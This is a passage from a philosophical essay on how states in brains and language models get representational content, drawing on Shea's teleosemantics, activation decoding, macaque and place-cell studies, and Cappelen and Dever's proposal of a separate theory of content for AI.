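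This limits what the theory explains, but it doesn't show that a model's states lack content. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because a parent smiles when she does it. Her clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, whatever evolution had prepared her to do. An etiological theory can treat rater feedback the way it treats the parent's smile.

### Decoding from neurons and from activations

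Brains and language models carry information in closely similar ways. In both, a property often varies with the combined activity of many units, so the pattern carries the information and no single unit has to represent the property. Researchers fit decoders to these patterns in much the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who decoded the locations of places from activations in Llama-2, an early open model from Meta.

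Researchers in both fields can also intervene on the patterns, but neuroscientists usually observe only a small part of the brain and can't repeat a trial under exactly the same conditions. Researchers with a model's weights can observe every activation and repeat a run exactly. So the causal evidence that informational and functional-role theories require is easier to obtain for models.

Larger models have more numbers to examine, and Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that this creates more opportunities for accidental correlation. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the apparent similarity between different models' activations disappeared. A working decoder is therefore weaker evidence of content in a large model than it may seem.

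### One mechanism with several tasks

Brains also reuse their parts. An area of the parietal cortex becomes more active as the number of items increases, whether the items are objects, flashes or tones. The comparisons it supports are approximate, so telling 5 from 10 is easier than telling 5 from 6 or 15 from 20. Shea argues that its activity represents number in every task, rather than objects in one and tones in another, and that another part of the brain keeps track of what the items are. This explains how people can judge whether they heard more tones than they saw dots.

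His reasoning favours giving a state the same content wherever the model reuses it. For example, if the same state responds to real complaints at one firm and to actors' complaints at another, its content at both could be "angry wording".

Another of Shea's examples shows how context can change what a signal does. Mante and colleagues (2013) trained macaques to watch a cloud of moving red and green dots. A symbol on the screen indicated which of two tasks the monkey had to do to earn juice. In one, it had to look towards a red or green target to match the more common dot colour. In the other, it had to look left or right to match the direction in which most of the dots were moving.

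Activity in the monkey's prefrontal cortex varied along one dimension with colour and along another with motion. Both signals were present in both tasks, but the colour signal drove the choice only in the colour task, and the motion signal only in the motion task. Shea concludes that the motion signal represents motion even when the monkey is judging colour. He rejects the view that the signal loses its content whenever it isn't in use, because the same signal guides the monkey's choice in the motion task.

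A structure that is inert for one prompt, meaning that it plays no part in the model's response, may still have content if the model uses it for other prompts.

The macaques' cells kept responding to colour and motion, so context changed the signals' effects more than the cells' tuning. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus do change their tuning. A cell that fires in one corner of a room may fire at an unrelated spot in another room, or not at all. A researcher who labelled the cell in the first room would misread it in the second. A structural theory can explain this, because on that theory the cell's content comes from its place in a pattern of activity, and the pattern differs between rooms.

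When a direction behaves strangely in a new context, an engineer would need to know which animal's case it resembles. If the direction still separates the same things but no longer drives the output, its role has changed. If it now separates different things, its content may have changed as well. After the chakra conversation, the "factual" direction still separated true from false answers about general science, so its tuning hadn't changed completely, as a place cell's can.

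### A separate theory for AI

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever tried to extend theories of human content to AI by removing the details that apply only to people. Their later paper explores the possibility that AI needs a fundamentally different theory. It starts from the idea that human words could have gotten their content in a different way. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because of a chain of past uses, but that chain matters partly because speakers treat it as relevant. If they had always ignored it, names would have worked differently.

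A system without intentions or conventions might also get its contents in another way. Cappelen and Dever suggest, as an example, that the meaning of GPT-3's sentences could depend on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that supplied much of its training text. The meaning of "snow is white" in the model's output would then depend partly on how the archive extracts and stores pages.

Cappelen and Dever recognise that the freedom to give AI a different theory of content from people needs a limit. Suppose Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs and belongs to no community of speakers, he replies that those requirements are for people, and that rocks get their contents from the arrangement of their quartz crystals. His theory is absurd, but we need to explain why. Cappelen and Dever propose asking what contents are for. For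 instance, chains of use are a good way to fix what names refer to because we use names to pass on information about distant things. A theory of content for AI should explain how the AI's contents could serve comparable purposes.

By that test, the suggestion about Common Crawl is incomplete. The archive's methods affect which texts reach the model, but the electricity supply does too, so this influence alone doesn't show that the methods fix what a sentence means. One would also have to explain how contents fixed this way help us understand the model's successes and mistakes, or learn something from its output.

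The comparison with brains gives us reason to keep one theory for brains and models. In both a child and a model, feedback can give states functions, and we explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. A shared theory can still allow for differences. Shea's theory already does so for animals, since functions in it can come from evolution, learning, persistence or design. Cappelen and Dever consider a single theory with different settings for different cases, and they suspect that the choice between this and several theories is largely a matter of terminology. They think the important question is whether combining the theories would hide useful generalisations.

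Using separate theories of content for brains and models could also hide a useful comparison. If a doctor and a model both look at a scan, and only the doctor is right about the tumour, we want to say that the model made a mistake the doctor avoided. That requires their states to be correct or incorrect about the same thing. Two theories could allow this if they assigned the same content for different reasons, but we would then need to explain what makes both of them theories of content, and that explanation would provide much of what a shared theory would.
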